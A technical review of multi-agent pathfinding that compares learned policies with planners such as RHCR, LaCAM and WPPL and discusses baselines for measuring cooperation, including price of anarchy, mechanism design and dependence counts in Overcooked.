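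Some learned policies, such as Follower and MATS-LP, also include a search. The gap between Follower and RHCR is therefore between two systems that search, Follower for each agent separately and RHCR for the whole team.

Published results for learned policies and planners often can't be compared. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found that both are tested on much the same kinds of map, but that planners are tested with far larger teams, on grids of up to 200 by 200 cells. Papers on planners often report how far a plan is from the best possible one, how much memory the search used and how many search nodes it expanded, while papers on learned policies report collisions, agents that never arrived, runs that hit the time limit and the computing time per decision.

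The two camps also leave each other's methods out of their comparisons. Skrynnik and colleagues note that pathfinding papers mostly omit general-purpose learning methods such as QMIX and MAMBA. Zheng and colleagues left purely learned policies out of their 2026 warehouse comparison because these had not consistently beaten planners like RHCR. In 2025, Wang and colleagues listed planning with large language models as a direction for future research.

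### One agent alone on a city map

POGEMA's pathfinding test puts a single agent on a large city map, so cooperation is impossible. Each run stops after 2,048 timesteps. Skrynnik and colleagues ran the one-shot and lifelong versions of each method on the same 80 problems.

| Method | Average timesteps, one-shot version | Average timesteps, lifelong version |
|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | 180 | |
| RHCR | | 180 |
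| MATS-LP | | 180 |
| Follower | | 181 |
| DCC | 190 | |
| ASwitcher | | 341 |
| LSwitcher | | 473 |
| MAMBA | 416 | 416 |
| SCRIMP | 756 | |
| QPLEX | 795 | 181 |
| QMIX | 1,056 | 462 |
| IQL | 1,097 | 901 |
| VDN | 1,114 | 1,610 |

Even with no other agents on the map, SCRIMP took 4.2 times as long as LaCAM on average. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that the policies were unused to being alone, and that the test maps were larger than the training maps and different from them. ASwitcher reached its goals sooner than MAMBA and the lifelong versions of QMIX, IQL and VDN, even though ASwitcher has no map of the obstacles and the others do.

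The margins of error suggest that the policies never reached the goal in some runs and did well in the rest. If SCRIMP took 4.2 times the shortest path in every run, its margin would be about 4.2 times LaCAM's ±21 timesteps, or ±88. The reported margin of ±183 is closer to the ±190 or so expected if SCRIMP took nearly the shortest path in about 69% of runs and never reached the goal in the other 31%, with those runs counted at the limit of 2,048 timesteps. On the same assumption, the one-shot version of MAMBA fails to reach the goal in about 13% of runs, QPLEX in 33%, QMIX in 47%, and IQL and VDN in about half.

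Navigation failures like these matter more in larger teams, because a one-shot run succeeds only if every agent arrives. If each agent has a 5% chance of getting lost, all 64 agents arrive in only about 4% of runs, even if they never get in each other's way. On POGEMA's city tiles, the five general-purpose methods (MAMBA, QPLEX, QMIX, IQL and VDN) solved no one-shot runs, even with 64 agents. Agents probably get lost less often on these tiles than on the much larger full city maps, but a modest rate would be enough to produce this result.

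Training made a large difference to QPLEX. On the same single-agent problems, its lifelong version was within 1% of the shortest path, while its one-shot version needed more than four times as long. The one-shot version also receives the goals of nearby agents as an input, but a lone agent has no neighbours whose goals could help or distract it.

A gap in team scores is more informative when the single-agent test shows that a method navigates well alone. On the city tiles, the lifelong version of QPLEX had 6% lower throughput than RHCR with 64 agents and 18% lower with 256. Since QPLEX's agents find their goals when alone, most of this gap must arise when they meet other agents. The lifelong version of QMIX had 13% lower throughput than RHCR with 64 agents, but its single-agent average suggests that it gets lost in about 15% of runs, so poor navigation could account for the whole gap at that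 team size.

However, cooperation can't be measured simply by subtracting the single-agent result from a team score. DCC navigated almost perfectly alone and SCRIMP did not, yet SCRIMP solved more of both the city-tile problems and the puzzles. SCRIMP normally receives messages from neighbours and may navigate better with them.

### Computing time

Skrynnik and colleagues also published each method's total computing time. The table covers the lifelong runs on the city tiles, which are 512 runs of 256 timesteps with 64, 128, 192 or 256 agents. The time per timestep and the average throughput over the four team sizes can be calculated from their figures.

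| Method | Total hours | Seconds per timestep | Average throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 6.28 | 0.17 | 3.48 |
| MATS-LP | 129.78 | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Follower | 0.77 | 0.02 | 3.27 |
| QPLEX | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.99 |
| ASwitcher | 1.76 | 0.05 | 2.63 |
| LSwitcher | 10.70 | 0.29 | 2.55 |
| MAMBA | 11.07 | 0.30 | 1.74 |

MATS-LP's average throughput was 1.5% higher than Follower's, but it used about 170 times as much computing time. The extra search helps more in tight spaces. On the puzzles, MATS-LP had a much larger lead and needed only about 15 times as long as Follower. Comparing the two by throughput alone would hide the difference in computing time.

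Decentralized policies did not always run faster than central planners, although researchers often argue for them because central planning takes a lot of computation. Follower came within 6% of RHCR's average throughput in an eighth of the time, but MATS-LP took 20 times as long as RHCR and completed fewer goals. In the one-shot runs on the same tiles, LaCAM finished in 14 minutes, while SCRIMP took 21.6 hours and DCC took 22.7 hours, and both got worse results.

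These totals sum the computation for all agents, but robots with their own computers could compute their moves at the same time. MATS-LP takes about 22 milliseconds per agent per timestep, which a robot with similar hardware could easily handle. A central planner can't divide its work between the robots in this way.

POGEMA's scalability score measures how runtime grows with team size and leaves out total runtime, so a method whose runtime doubles when the team doubles scores 1, however long it takes. In the one-shot warehouse test, DCC was the slowest method but had the same scalability score as SCRIMP. MAMBA was also slow but scaled better than the rest. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest it scaled well because running its large network takes up most of the runtime at any team size. RHCR scaled worst in the lifelong test because it has to find collision-free paths for the whole team several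 timesteps ahead.

### Ten thousand agents

In October 2026, Choe compared a learned policy with planners and other learned methods on six maps with 10,000 agents. The usual range for learned policies in the survey ends at 100 agents. The maps are a warehouse, a parcel-sorting centre, parts of Berlin and Paris, and two random maps with obstacles in 10% and 20% of the cells. The agents fill 17–26% of the free cells. Runs last 3,200 timesteps on the warehouse and sorting maps and 2,500 on the others, and each map has eight sets of starting positions and tasks.

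Choe trained one kind of policy for the warehouse and sorting maps and another for the city and random maps, both on small maps with at most 160 agents. The results are averages over three training runs of each kind.

The comparison includes several methods whose names are new here:

- SILLM is a learned policy that imitates a planner and uses PIBT to resolve collisions. The variant SILLM-BD steers agents by shortest distances, SILLM-SG by fixed preferred directions of travel, and SILLM-DG by routes that avoid congestion.
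- OnlineGGO is PIBT with learned traffic costs.
- TrafficFlow is PIBT with routes that avoid congestion.
- LLLG is a planner that uses LaCAM over a short window and replans as it goes.

The table gives throughput in goals per timestep, with the highest figure for each map in bold. The second column gives the range of computing times over the six maps.

| Method | Milliseconds per timestep | Warehouse | Sorting centre | Berlin | Paris | Random 10% | Random 20% |
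|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's policy | 6–9 | 42.31 | 44.20 | **32.99** | **33.17** | 54.19 | **47.52** |
| WPPL | 1,187–1,809 | **42.79** | **44.25** | 19.86 | 22.23 | 53.45 | 34.28 |
| LLLG | 1,471–2,117 | 17.57 | 42.33 | 19.53 | 20.28 | **54.80** | 45.90 |
| SILLM-SG | 13 | 42.25 | 43.98 | 21.62 | 22.53 | 52.49 | 32.53 |
| SILLM-DG | 277–443 | 35.40 | 39.39 | 30.02 | 30.89 | 50.50 | 44.15 |
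| SILLM-BD | 13 | 27.27 | 42.91 | 19.16 | 18.68 | 53.73 | 44.09 |
| OnlineGGO | 2,420–3,685 | 32.22 | 38.13 | 26.15 | 27.93 | 50.15 | 41.72 |
| TrafficFlow | 199–369 | 27.45 | 36.98 | 27.12 | 27.10 | 46.94 | 39.62 |
| PIBT | 7 | 19.07 | 32.48 | 14.92 | 15.39 | 46.52 | 30.19 |
| Follower | 2,484–3,903 | 8.52 | 27.14 | 8.78 | 10.08 | 40.34 | 26.53 |

The policy had the highest throughput on three of the six maps. On the other three it was close behind the best planner. Its throughput was about 1% lower than WPPL's in the warehouse, 0.1% lower than WPPL's in the sorting centre, and 1% lower than LLLG's on the emptier random map. On Berlin and Paris it beat the next best method, SILLM-DG, by 10% and 7%, and all three training runs beat it on both maps.

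This policy is central because one network processes the positions and goals of all agents at every timestep. WPPL is also central, so central control and knowledge of the whole team cannot explain a gap between the two. The comparison is good evidence that a learned method can direct traffic as well as a planner does, but it does not test whether agents that decide for themselves from local views could do the same.

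Part of the difference in computing time comes from hardware, since Choe ran the policy on a fast graphics card, PIBT and TrafficFlow on a single processor thread, and WPPL's search on eight threads. PIBT took about as long as the policy despite running on much cheaper hardware, but its throughput in the warehouse was less than half the policy's. The policy's times also exclude preparing distance tables, which takes 18 to 29 seconds per map. On Berlin, that is about as long as the 2,500-timestep run itself, although the tables can be reused.

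WPPL's scores depend on how long it searches. Choe gave it 40,000 rounds of improvement per planning call in the main comparison and tested fewer rounds on the random map with 10% obstacles.

| WPPL's rounds of improvement | Throughput | Milliseconds per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 51.87 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 52.73 | 449 |
| 40,000 | 53.45 | 1,530 |

On the warehouse map, most of WPPL's throughput comes from the first few thousand rounds of search. The search matters more with obstacles in 20% of the cells, where cutting the rounds from 40,000 to 2,500 lowered throughput from 34.28 to 28.34. With 40,000 rounds, WPPL took more than a second per timestep on all six maps, which would break the one-second limit of the League of Robot Runners. If WPPL stopped earlier to meet that limit, the policy's small deficit in the warehouse might disappear, since WPPL's throughput there with 2,500 rounds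 was 41.97, slightly lower than the policy's.

### Familiar and unfamiliar maps

Follower came last on all six of these maps, although its throughput was only 6% lower than RHCR's on POGEMA's city tiles with 256 agents. Choe used the published version of Follower, which was trained on 40 mazes with 128 or 256 agents, whereas the SILLM policies were trained on smaller versions of the test maps. The gap between Follower and SILLM is therefore partly due to SILLM's training on similar maps.

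Choe isolated this effect in an experiment with the central policy, testing each of the two kinds of policy on the other's maps and training another policy on both sets of training maps.

| Training maps | Warehouse | Sorting centre | Berlin | Paris | Random 10% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse and sorting layouts | 42.31 | 44.20 | 7.22 | 10.68 | 54.24 | 46.04 |
| City, random and two-area layouts | 38.75 | 43.40 | 32.98 | 32.97 | 54.19 | 47.52 |
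| All of these layouts | 41.64 | 44.05 | 31.77 | 29.19 | 54.23 | 47.36 |

The policy has the same design, central control and view of the whole team in every row. On Berlin, changing only its training maps takes it from first place to below every other method. The 7.22 came from a policy that hadn't trained on streets, so it doesn't show that learned policies can't coordinate large teams. Changing the training maps matters much less on the random maps, so training on some kinds of layout prepares a policy for others.

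A policy can fail because of how its inputs are scaled. RAILGUN, the learned planner that chooses a move for each cell, completed at most 0.01 goals per timestep with 10,000 agents. Its inputs include each agent's identifying number and distance to its goal, and with that many agents both exceed the values it saw in training. When Choe rescaled the two inputs to the training range, throughput rose to between 1.2 and 5.6. RAILGUN's published tests used at most 256 agents, so its failure with 10,000 is little evidence of how well it works at the size its developers built it for. On small random maps with 8 agents, it completed 0.52 goals per timestep, compared with 0.61 for the central policy.

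Familiarity can't explain every difference, because the central policy never trained with more than 160 agents, yet it did better relative to the planners with 10,000 agents than in some smaller tests. On small random maps with 8 to 64 agents, its throughput was 1–5% lower than RHCR's. With 600 agents on a map of 64 by 64 cells, its throughput was 3% lower than WPPL's and 6% lower than SILLM-BD's.

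### Learned priorities inside a planner

Another way to combine the two approaches is to have a planner find the paths and a trained network make one of the planner's decisions. In Zheng and colleagues' March 2026 study, the network proposes the order in which agents plan. The planner looks 20 timesteps ahead and tries five orders every five timesteps.

The comparison used two warehouse layouts. One is a halved version of an Amazon fulfilment centre, with obstacles in 15% of the cells. The other imitates a warehouse by the automation company Symbotic, with obstacles in 57% of the cells and narrow cross-aisles where agents easily jam. Each run lasted 800 timesteps, and every method had one second of processor time per planning step. The table shows the results converted to goals per timestep for the whole team.

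| Method | Amazon, 80 agents | Amazon, 100 | Amazon, 120 | Symbotic, 80 agents | Symbotic, 100 | Symbotic, 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned orders | 3.18 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.70 |
| Random orders | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| WPPL | 2.97 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.51 |
| RHCR | 2.21 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| PIBT | 2.12 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

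The learned orders beat the random ones everywhere, by 3% with 80 agents on the Amazon layout and by 38% with 120 agents on the Symbotic layout. These comparisons are more informative about coordination than most, because both versions use the same planner, the same information and almost the same computing time. They differ only in the order in which agents plan, which largely determines which agents have to go around others.

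The comparison with other planners is less clear. RHCR had the highest throughput with 80 agents on the Symbotic layout, then collapsed when its search could no longer finish in time. The results in the table therefore depend heavily on team size, and Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods with each at its own best team size and planning window. In that comparison, learned orders completed 3,364 tasks per run on the Amazon layout, against 3,170 for random orders and 3,132 for WPPL. On the Symbotic layout, they completed 1,740, against 1,666 for RHCR. The lead over the next best method shrinks to 6% on the Amazon layout and 4% on the Symbotic layout, where the difference is smaller than the variation between RHCR's runs.

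Letting the agents with the longest remaining journeys plan first is a simple alternative to the network that takes little compute. Zheng and colleagues compared this rule, which produces a single order, with five orders from the network, and the network's throughput was higher in every setting. Their other results allow a comparison with just one order from the network. On the Amazon layout, the network's throughput was still 12–28% higher than the rule's. On the Symbotic layout, it was 2% higher with 80 agents, 5% lower with 100 and 9% higher with 120, so much of the network's advantage there came from trying more orders.

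To see what the network does in a jam, the researchers ran the planner with random orders on the Symbotic layout until traffic began to clog, then switched to learned orders after 30 planning steps. About 15 planning steps later, the number of completed tasks began to rise again. At that point, agents near the edge of the jam were moving away from their goals, which opened the aisle for agents deeper in the crowd and let the planner send the others forward again. This was a single run, but the switch changed only the planning order, so the recovery most likely came from better choices about which agents give way.

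## Comparing a team with one that does not cooperate

Zheng and colleagues could attribute part of their planner's throughput to better choices about who gives way, because they also ran the planner with random orders. Most scores have no such control. Readers can't tell from a sum of costs of 2,200 how much the agents helped each other unless they know what the sum would have been without that help. As a reference, researchers use the agents' shortest paths, a team whose agents plan alone, a team of self-interested agents, or the same method with one coordinating part removed.

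### Agents that ignore each other

The simplest reference is the sum of the agents' shortest path lengths. In the corridor, this sum is 8, and the best plan's total is 11. A total of 8 would require A and B to both be in cell 3 at timestep 2, so the agents cannot achieve it even if they cooperate fully.

Conflict-based search, an optimal planner, starts from these colliding paths, as Wang and colleagues describe. It picks a collision and splits the problem in two, with each half barring a different one of the two agents from the contested cell at that timestep. In the corridor, whichever agent it bars from cell 3 at timestep 2 needs at least five timesteps, so the total cannot be below 9. The search keeps adding such bans until it finds a plan without collisions, with a total of 11. Each round can raise the lower bound, but on a crowded map the search may run out of time long before reaching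 the optimum.

In *Multi-Agent Path Finding for Self Interested Agents*, Bnaya, Stern and colleagues (2013) give an example where the bound, the best plan and the uncoordinated result all differ. In it, the shortest paths of three agents cross the same cell at the same timestep.

| What the agents do | Sum of costs |
|---|---|
| Each follows its shortest path, ignoring collisions | 8 |
| One goes through the cell and two take a detour | 10 |
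| All three head for the cell, and two have to wait | 11 |

Only one agent can use the cell at that timestep, so each of the others loses at least one timestep and the best possible total is 10. A plan with this total is 25% above the bound, but it saves one timestep compared with the uncoordinated agents, which is the most that cooperation could save.

On large maps, the best plan is usually unknown and only the bound is available. On the Berlin map, Choe's agents completed far fewer tasks than they would have alone, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall a better policy could recover.

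### Agents that plan alone

Running a team without cooperation gives a reference that the agents can reach. Silver used Local Repair A*, the standard method in games at the time, as the reference. Each agent searches for a path to its goal, ignoring all other agents except those next to it. When it is about to enter an occupied cell, it searches again from its current position. Agents often go round in circles this way, so each forced change of route raises an agent's "agitation level", which adds random noise to its distance estimates to encourage it to try another route.

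The noise doesn't help in the corridor. Suppose A reaches cell 3 while B is in cell 4. Each agent's search finds the corridor blocked by the other, so there is no route for the noise to alter. Neither agent has a reason to enter the bay, which doesn't lead to either goal.

The test maps had obstacles in 20% of the cells, and the agents had random starts and goals. Silver counted an agent as a failure if it ran out of time, found no route or collided with another agent. The table shows the results with 100 agents. HCA* is Cooperative A* with better distance estimates, and the WHCA* results are for a version that plans 16 steps ahead.

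| Measure | Local Repair A* | Cooperative planners |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that failed | about 20% | under 2% (WHCA*) |
| Path length compared with the shortest-path bound | more than twice as long | about 20% longer (Cooperative A* and HCA*) |
| Returns to a cell the agent had already visited | more than ten times as many as WHCA* | at most 1.5 per agent (WHCA*) |

The path lengths cover only the time until an agent first reaches its goal. The usual sum of costs would also count the extra time when an agent later leaves its goal to let another through, so leaving it out slightly favours the cooperative planners. If the averages also leave out agents that never arrived, they favour Local Repair A*, which had more of those.

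A bigger problem is that the two kinds of planner differ in more than cooperation. Silver's cooperative agents can plan to wait, while agents using Local Repair A* only react when another agent is already in the way. The random noise also sends agents on detours unrelated to cooperation. Some of the gap therefore comes from Local Repair A* being a poor planner.

The choice of non-cooperative baseline can greatly affect how much cooperation appears to help. In the first POGEMA test, random waits raised the success rate of agents that planned alone from 12% to 94%. A cooperative planner with a 95% success rate would look far better than the agents without waits but hardly better than the agents with them.

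WHCA* allows a cleaner comparison, because its window sets how far ahead an agent takes the others' plans into account. Silver found that as the window shrinks, fewer agents arrive and their paths get longer, until the planner behaves much like Local Repair A*. The search method stays the same, so the decline mostly reflects the agents having less information about each other's plans. Silver recommends a window as long as the longest expected bottleneck, which is about one timestep per agent when a group moves through a door together.

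### Self-interested agents

Agents that plan alone may fail to help because they don't know what the others will do, while a self-interested agent may know and still put its own arrival first.

Economists compare outcomes by their social welfare, the sum of what an outcome is worth to everyone. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's welfare as v<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>, where v<sub>i</sub> is the value of arriving, c<sub>i</sub> the cost of each timestep and k<sub>i</sub> the number of timesteps. If every agent has v<sub>i</sub> = 0 and c<sub>i</sub> = 1, social welfare is the negative of the sum of costs, so the plan with the highest welfare has the lowest sum of costs.

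A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome that a central authority could impose. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou formalised it in 1999. For costs, it is

price of anarchy = total cost of the worst equilibrium / lowest possible total cost

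The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The corridor has equilibria at both extremes. Suppose a run stops after 100 timesteps and an agent that never arrives has a cost of 100.

| What the agents do | Sum of costs | Ratio to the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One uses the bay and the other goes through | 11 | 1 |
| Both stay where they are | 200 | 18.2 |

Staying put is an equilibrium because each agent is standing on the other's goal, so if either never moves, the other can't arrive. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 18.2, or 36.4 if the time limit doubles.

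If agents regard a colliding path as worthless, the plan with the lowest total arrival time is always an equilibrium. If one agent could arrive sooner without colliding with the others' planned paths, the others would arrive as before and the total would fall, so the plan would not have been the best. Self-interested agents lose time compared with a cooperative team when they settle on a worse equilibrium, or when they don't know each other's plans well enough to settle on any.

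*Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (Hanaka, Melissinos and Ono, 2026) proves a similar result for a model without timesteps, in which agents incur costs only for meeting others head-on. The price of stability is always 1, but the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In the paper's example, two agents start at each corner of a triangle, one bound for each of the other corners. If all take the direct side, each meets one oncoming agent, and their costs add up to 6. An agent that changed route alone would meet two, so nobody changes. If all six travel clockwise, nobody meets anyone and the total is 0. Three of them then travel twice as far, which adds no cost in this model but would increase a sum of costs that included distance.

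Losses from selfishness are smaller in some other models. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied drivers who each take the fastest available route. If delays grow linearly with traffic, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum. This limit doesn't apply to grids. Drivers on a busy road all suffer the same delay, as Bnaya and colleagues point out, but agents that want the same cell go through one after another. The first is not delayed, the second waits one timestep and the third waits two.

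In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) studied two selfish agents that travel to separate goals and can pass some places, such as gates, faster together. At least one equilibrium always exists, and if the agents cooperate in it, they do so along one continuous stretch of their journeys. The price of anarchy was about 1.03 to 1.05, while agents that travelled alone needed 1.14 to 1.49 times the best total time. Selfish agents got most of the benefit of cooperating in that setting, so agents that travel alone would be a poor stand-in for them.

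In their study of taxes on contested cells, Bnaya and colleagues simulated how selfish agents might behave and did not calculate equilibria. Each agent plans its cheapest path as if the others did not exist. When several agents want the same cell, the simulation picks one agent at random to reserve its next few steps, and the others replan around it.

The researchers then taxed particular cells or moves at particular timesteps. Their algorithm predicts the agents' paths, adds taxes where the paths collide, and repeats this until the predicted paths no longer collide. In the example with three agents, a tax on two of the approaches to the shared cell makes two agents take the detour. The total drops from 11 to 10, and no agent incurs a tax.

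With two to five agents on a 3 by 3 grid, every version of the tax method except the simplest always beat the untaxed agents, even with taxes counted as costs. The best versions came close to the optimal plan. The method also lowered the total cost for 10 agents on a large game map, where the agents paid very little tax because most of them avoided the taxed cells.

Like the agents that plan alone, these "selfish" agents do badly partly because they do not expect other agents to be there. Agents that cared about the team but planned in the same way would choose the same paths. Taxes therefore help by giving the agents information about congestion as well as by changing their incentives.

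**Payments for honest reports.** A central planner can't find the plan with the highest welfare if agents lie about how much a delay costs them. Suppose each timestep costs A 3 units and B 1 unit, and the planner must choose between the corridor's two best plans.

| Plan | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B uses the bay | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| A uses the bay | 18 | 5 | 23 |

B should use the bay. But if B claims a penalty of 4 units per timestep, the planner sends A into the bay instead, and B arrives one timestep sooner.

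Friedrich and colleagues prevent this by charging each agent for the harm its report does to the others. The planner finds the plan it would have chosen if it had ignored that agent's interests, and the agent pays the difference in the others' welfare between the two plans. With honest reports, A pays 1 unit, because B would have arrived one timestep sooner if the planner had ignored A's interests. B pays nothing. If B lies, it gains a timestep worth 1 unit but pays 3, the value A loses by arriving a timestep later. Honest reporting is the best choice for each agent, whatever the other reports.

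Their most scalable method draws 100 random planning orders, plans the agents one after another in each order, and picks the plan with the highest reported welfare. It achieved higher welfare than a single random order without payments on maps where the optimal version was too slow. The size of the gain is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how much the researchers let the agents' costs vary. The agents follow the planner's paths in both cases, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing a good order, much like the random-order control of Zheng and colleagues. It doesn't measure what would happen if selfish agents chose their own moves.

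In a test with 1,810 agents on a map of 32 by 32 cells, almost all payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the agents caused each other little harm, but the payments don't measure all of the harm. In the corridor, A delays B by two timesteps compared with B having the map to itself, and A pays for only one. With so many agents and only 100 plans to choose from, one agent's report will rarely change which plan wins, so most agents would pay nothing even on a badly congested map. There can be more agents than cells because agents can wait off the map before they start and vanish when they arrive. This also removes one of the main reasons for giving way, since no agent ever has to leave its goal to let another through.

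### Removing one coordinating part

Researchers can remove a part of a method that coordinates the agents and measure how much worse the score gets. Choe did this by retraining the central policy without its allocation step, which makes repeated adjustments to reduce the number of agents heading for the same cell and penalises moves into a cell whose occupant is likely to come the other way. The simulator still blocked colliding moves.

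The table shows throughput on two random maps of 256 by 256 cells, averaged over three training runs.

| Cells with obstacles | Agents | With allocation | Without allocation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 33.26 | 33.16 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 54.19 | 53.40 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 64.09 | 62.52 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 6,000 | 30.64 | 30.24 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 47.53 | 44.81 | 5.7% |
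| 20% | 12,000 | 54.47 | 27.85 | 49% |

With 12,000 agents, removing allocation lowered throughput by 2.4% on one map and by almost half on the other, which has more obstacles. The value of coordination therefore depends on the map. It also depends on the number of agents, since the loss on the map with more obstacles was small until the team grew from 10,000 to 12,000. Without allocation, those extra agents lowered throughput from 44.81 to 27.85, so the team had passed the point where adding agents causes a jam.

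More obstacles also leave less room, but crowding alone doesn't explain the difference between the maps. The emptier map loses 2.4% of its throughput with 12,000 agents, when it is about 20% full, while the other loses 5.7% with 10,000 agents, when it is about 19% full. With more obstacles, agents that want the same cell have fewer ways around each other. On real street layouts with 10,000 agents, removing allocation cut throughput by 43% in Berlin and 32% in Paris, compared with 4% in the warehouse and 0.2% in the parcel-sorting centre.

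A test on an easy map could make a coordinating component look useless. A test could also overstate the value of coordination, because the component may do more than coordinate. Allocation, for example, helped the policy learn faster, and the gap to the version without it narrowed as training went on. Some of the performance lost by removing it may therefore come from less effective training.

Removing one part at a time can also hide how much coordination matters if another part can do the same job. In the warehouse, a policy that considered only the next move instead of the next four lost 5% of its throughput, and one without allocation lost 4%. With both changes, the policy lost 47% on average, though the three training runs differed widely. Looking further ahead seems to prevent conflicts early enough that allocation matters less, and allocation seems to make up for some of the conflicts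 created by a policy that looks only one move ahead.

Without allocation, the agents can still cooperate because the central network can steer traffic away from congested areas. The loss from removing allocation measures what allocation adds to that steering, which is less than the value of all the coordination in the policy.

The comparison also depends on whether the researcher retrains the policy. In another control, Choe removed the network's traffic scores without retraining, but kept allocation and the agents' preference for short routes. Throughput fell to between 0.3 and 4.5 goals per timestep on the six large maps, and 92% of the agents in the warehouse completed no task. The remaining parts had settings tuned to work with the network, so the drop probably overstates what the network contributes.

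The same problem arises when researchers test whether messages between agents help. If they switch off the messages in a policy trained with them, the policy receives inputs that did not occur in training, and its score may drop for that reason alone. Retraining without messages avoids this. Comparing two policies, only one of which communicates, is less informative because the policies also differ in other ways. The PICO experiment doesn't test communication, because the agents exchanged messages in both versions.

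## Who gives way and who depends on whom

Removing a method's coordination component shows how much worse a team does without it, but not which agents give way to which. Researchers have to look at the moves within a run to find that out. They also need to know whether the agents needed each other at all.

### Required and optional cooperation

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) examines when a planning problem requires more than one agent, rather than merely allowing cooperation. It shows that this is intractable to decide in general. It then looks for the conditions that make cooperation necessary, treating teams of identical agents separately from teams with different abilities. If none of these conditions holds, one agent can solve the problem alone.

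Pathfinding needs a slightly different definition, because no agent can reach a goal on another's behalf. One could say that a problem requires giving way if every collision-free plan delays at least one agent, as in the corridor example. Two agents crossing an open floor usually have several shortest paths, so neither has to wait. On small maps, an optimal planner can test for this, since no agent has to give way if the lowest sum of costs equals the total length of the agents' shortest paths.

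Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested how much this difference matters in the cooking game Overcooked. Two players on a grid put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. In the "forced coordination" layout, a counter separates the players, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. In the "counter circuit" layout, either player can make soup alone, but passing onions over the counter saves walking.

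### Measuring dependence between actions

Biswas and colleagues describe each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it changes. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact. An action by agent j and a later action by agent i form a dependence if

add(a<sub>j</sub>) ⊆ pre(a<sub>i</sub>)

where add(a<sub>j</sub>) is the set of facts that j's action makes true and pre(a<sub>i</sub>) is the set that i's action requires. Agent j is the giver and agent i the receiver.

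A dependence is constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a delivered soup, and doesn't go round in a loop. A loop occurs if the giver gets the object back in the same state or the receiver has already held it in that state. Two cooks who pass one onion back and forth therefore gain nothing on this measure.

The researchers tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, each trained with a varied set of artificial partners and rewarded only for soups. In the study, 36 students, five of them in a pilot, played 60-second rounds with these agents. The table shows the averages per round.

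| Trained agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive dependences, optional | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive dependences, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

Reward and dependence had a correlation of 0.81 where cooperation was required, but only 0.19 where it was optional. When the agents played with copies of themselves in the optional layout, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, but COLE's team had 10.23 constructive dependences and HSP's had 1.82. Two cooks can therefore earn the same reward by working together or by working mostly independently.

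The strong correlation in the required layout is less informative than it looks. All four agents have almost exactly one constructive dependence for every five points. A soup seems to be worth 20 points, and it requires four handovers (three onions and a dish). Counting handovers there is much the same as counting soups, so the measure adds information only where the players have a choice.

Players' impressions were not a reliable substitute for counting how often their partners cooperated. In the optional layout, players rated their partner's response to their attempts to work together at 3.33 out of 5 on average, significantly above the neutral 3. Yet the trained agents did not use 70–98% of the openings that the humans created. In the required layout, they did not use 37–41%. Some of these openings may not have been invitations, because a player who puts down an onion just to free their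 hands also creates one.

### Counting moves that make room

On a grid, the corresponding fact is that a cell is free. Agent j frees the cell by leaving it, and agent i needs it to be free in order to enter. Taken literally, this definition would count every step of a queue, since each agent depends on the one in front moving on. Walking ahead of another agent isn't giving way, so the count should include only moves that leave the agent making them worse off.

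An agent's delay can be split up for this purpose. Let d be the length of the agent's shortest path to its goal from where it stands, on an empty map. The time it loses in one timestep is

loss = 1 + d after the timestep − d before it

An action's loss is 0 for a step towards the goal, 1 for a wait and 2 for a step away, because the agent must also make up the lost ground. An agent's losses up to its final arrival add up to its delay. In the corridor's best plan, all the losses come from two actions.

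| Timestep | Action that loses time | Loss | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A waits in cell 2 | 1 | B enters cell 3 |
| 3 | B moves into the bay | 2 | A enters cell 3 |

Both agents give way once, and each of the three timesteps they lose helps the other agent advance. If A and B keep trying to enter cell 3, each loses a timestep per attempt without helping the other.

The two tests from Overcooked also apply here. When PIBT gets stuck in the corridor, A pushes B from cell 4 back into cell 5. B loses two timesteps and A advances, but A never reaches its goal, so the move fails the test of contributing to a goal. The loop test would detect agents that give way too readily. Suppose A enters cell 3 but steps back so that B can leave the bay, and B then returns to the bay to let A through again. Each has made room for the other, and the total delay has risen from 3 to 7.

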